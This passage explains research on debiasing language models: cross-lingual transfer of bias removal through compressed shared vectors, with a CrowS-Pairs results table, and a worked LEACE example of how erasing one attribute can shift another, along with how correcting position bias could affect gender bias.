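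Peng, Hu and colleagues tried to increase this similarity in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025). In the generative model they used, Aya-expanse-8B, vectors for sentences with the same meaning clustered by language. They trained a small network on about 153,000 TED talk sentences in English, French, German and Dutch. Its encoder compresses a vector from any of the four languages to 128 numbers, and a separate decoder for each language rebuilds the model's vector from them. After training, translations of the same sentence had almost the same compressed vector.

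They then removed bias either from the model's original vectors or from the compressed ones, using English text to find the directions. The table shows how far the share of stereotyped choices on CrowS-Pairs was from 50%, in percentage points, averaged over gender, race and religion:

| Test language | No debiasing | INLP, original | INLP, compressed | Sent-Debias, original | Sent-Debias, compressed |
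|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

With the original vectors, English debiasing had little effect on the other languages. INLP hardly reduced bias in English either, so the poor transfer is less informative because there was little improvement to carry over. With the compressed vectors, every score fell. Some of this could come from the compression, because squeezing a vector into 128 numbers and rebuilding it may weaken stereotyped preferences even without removing a bias direction. The main comparison does not separate the effect of compression from that of debiasing.

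The test is also small. Each score averages samples of 40 sentence pairs, and Peng and colleagues treat only deviations above 12.5 points as significant. The German score was already below that threshold before debiasing. The best language to debias with was not always English, nor was it always the language under test.

Lauscher and colleagues' adapters provide the more direct evidence for encoders: after training on English text alone, they reduced gender bias in multilingual BERT's German vectors. This transfer may not occur in every encoder, since *Bias Beyond English* (2025) describes a large gap between how XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual encoder, represents English and how it represents other languages.

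### Between social and non-social biases

The spillover experiments described so far cover only social biases. In search, Kim and colleagues addressed gender and political bias separately and did not report whether correcting one changed the other. A developer may also want to erase information about a document's source or language from its embedding, which can affect gender bias when source or language is correlated with gender in the data.

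Suppose that two archives are the same size, and that 80% of the texts in archive A and 20% of those in archive B are about men. Each embedding has one number for the archive (1 for A, −1 for B) and one for gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman). The texts in A average (1, 0.6) and those in B (−1, −0.6). To make the averages equal, LEACE sets the archive number to zero, subtracts 0.6 from the gender number of every text in A and adds 0.6 to that of every text in B:

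| Gender number | Archive A | Archive B |
|---|---|---|
| Men, before → after | 1 → 0.4 | 1 → 1.6 |
| Women, before → after | −1 → −1.6 | −1 → −0.4 |

Erasing the source has given the archives equal averages, but it has also created a new preference between them. A search for texts about men would tend to favour archive B, and a search for texts about women would tend to favour archive A. The developer can avoid this by fitting the filter to a sample with equal numbers of texts about men and women from each archive. The averages then differ only in the archive number, so the filter leaves gender unchanged.

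Correcting position bias could also affect gender bias. Wikipedia biographies usually describe a person's career before their family and private life, so an encoder corrected to give more weight to the end of a document would represent more of each person's family life. If biographies of women include more about family than those of men, this could strengthen the association between women and family, even though the training never targeted gender. A developer could check by running a gender bias test such as SEAT before and after the correction.
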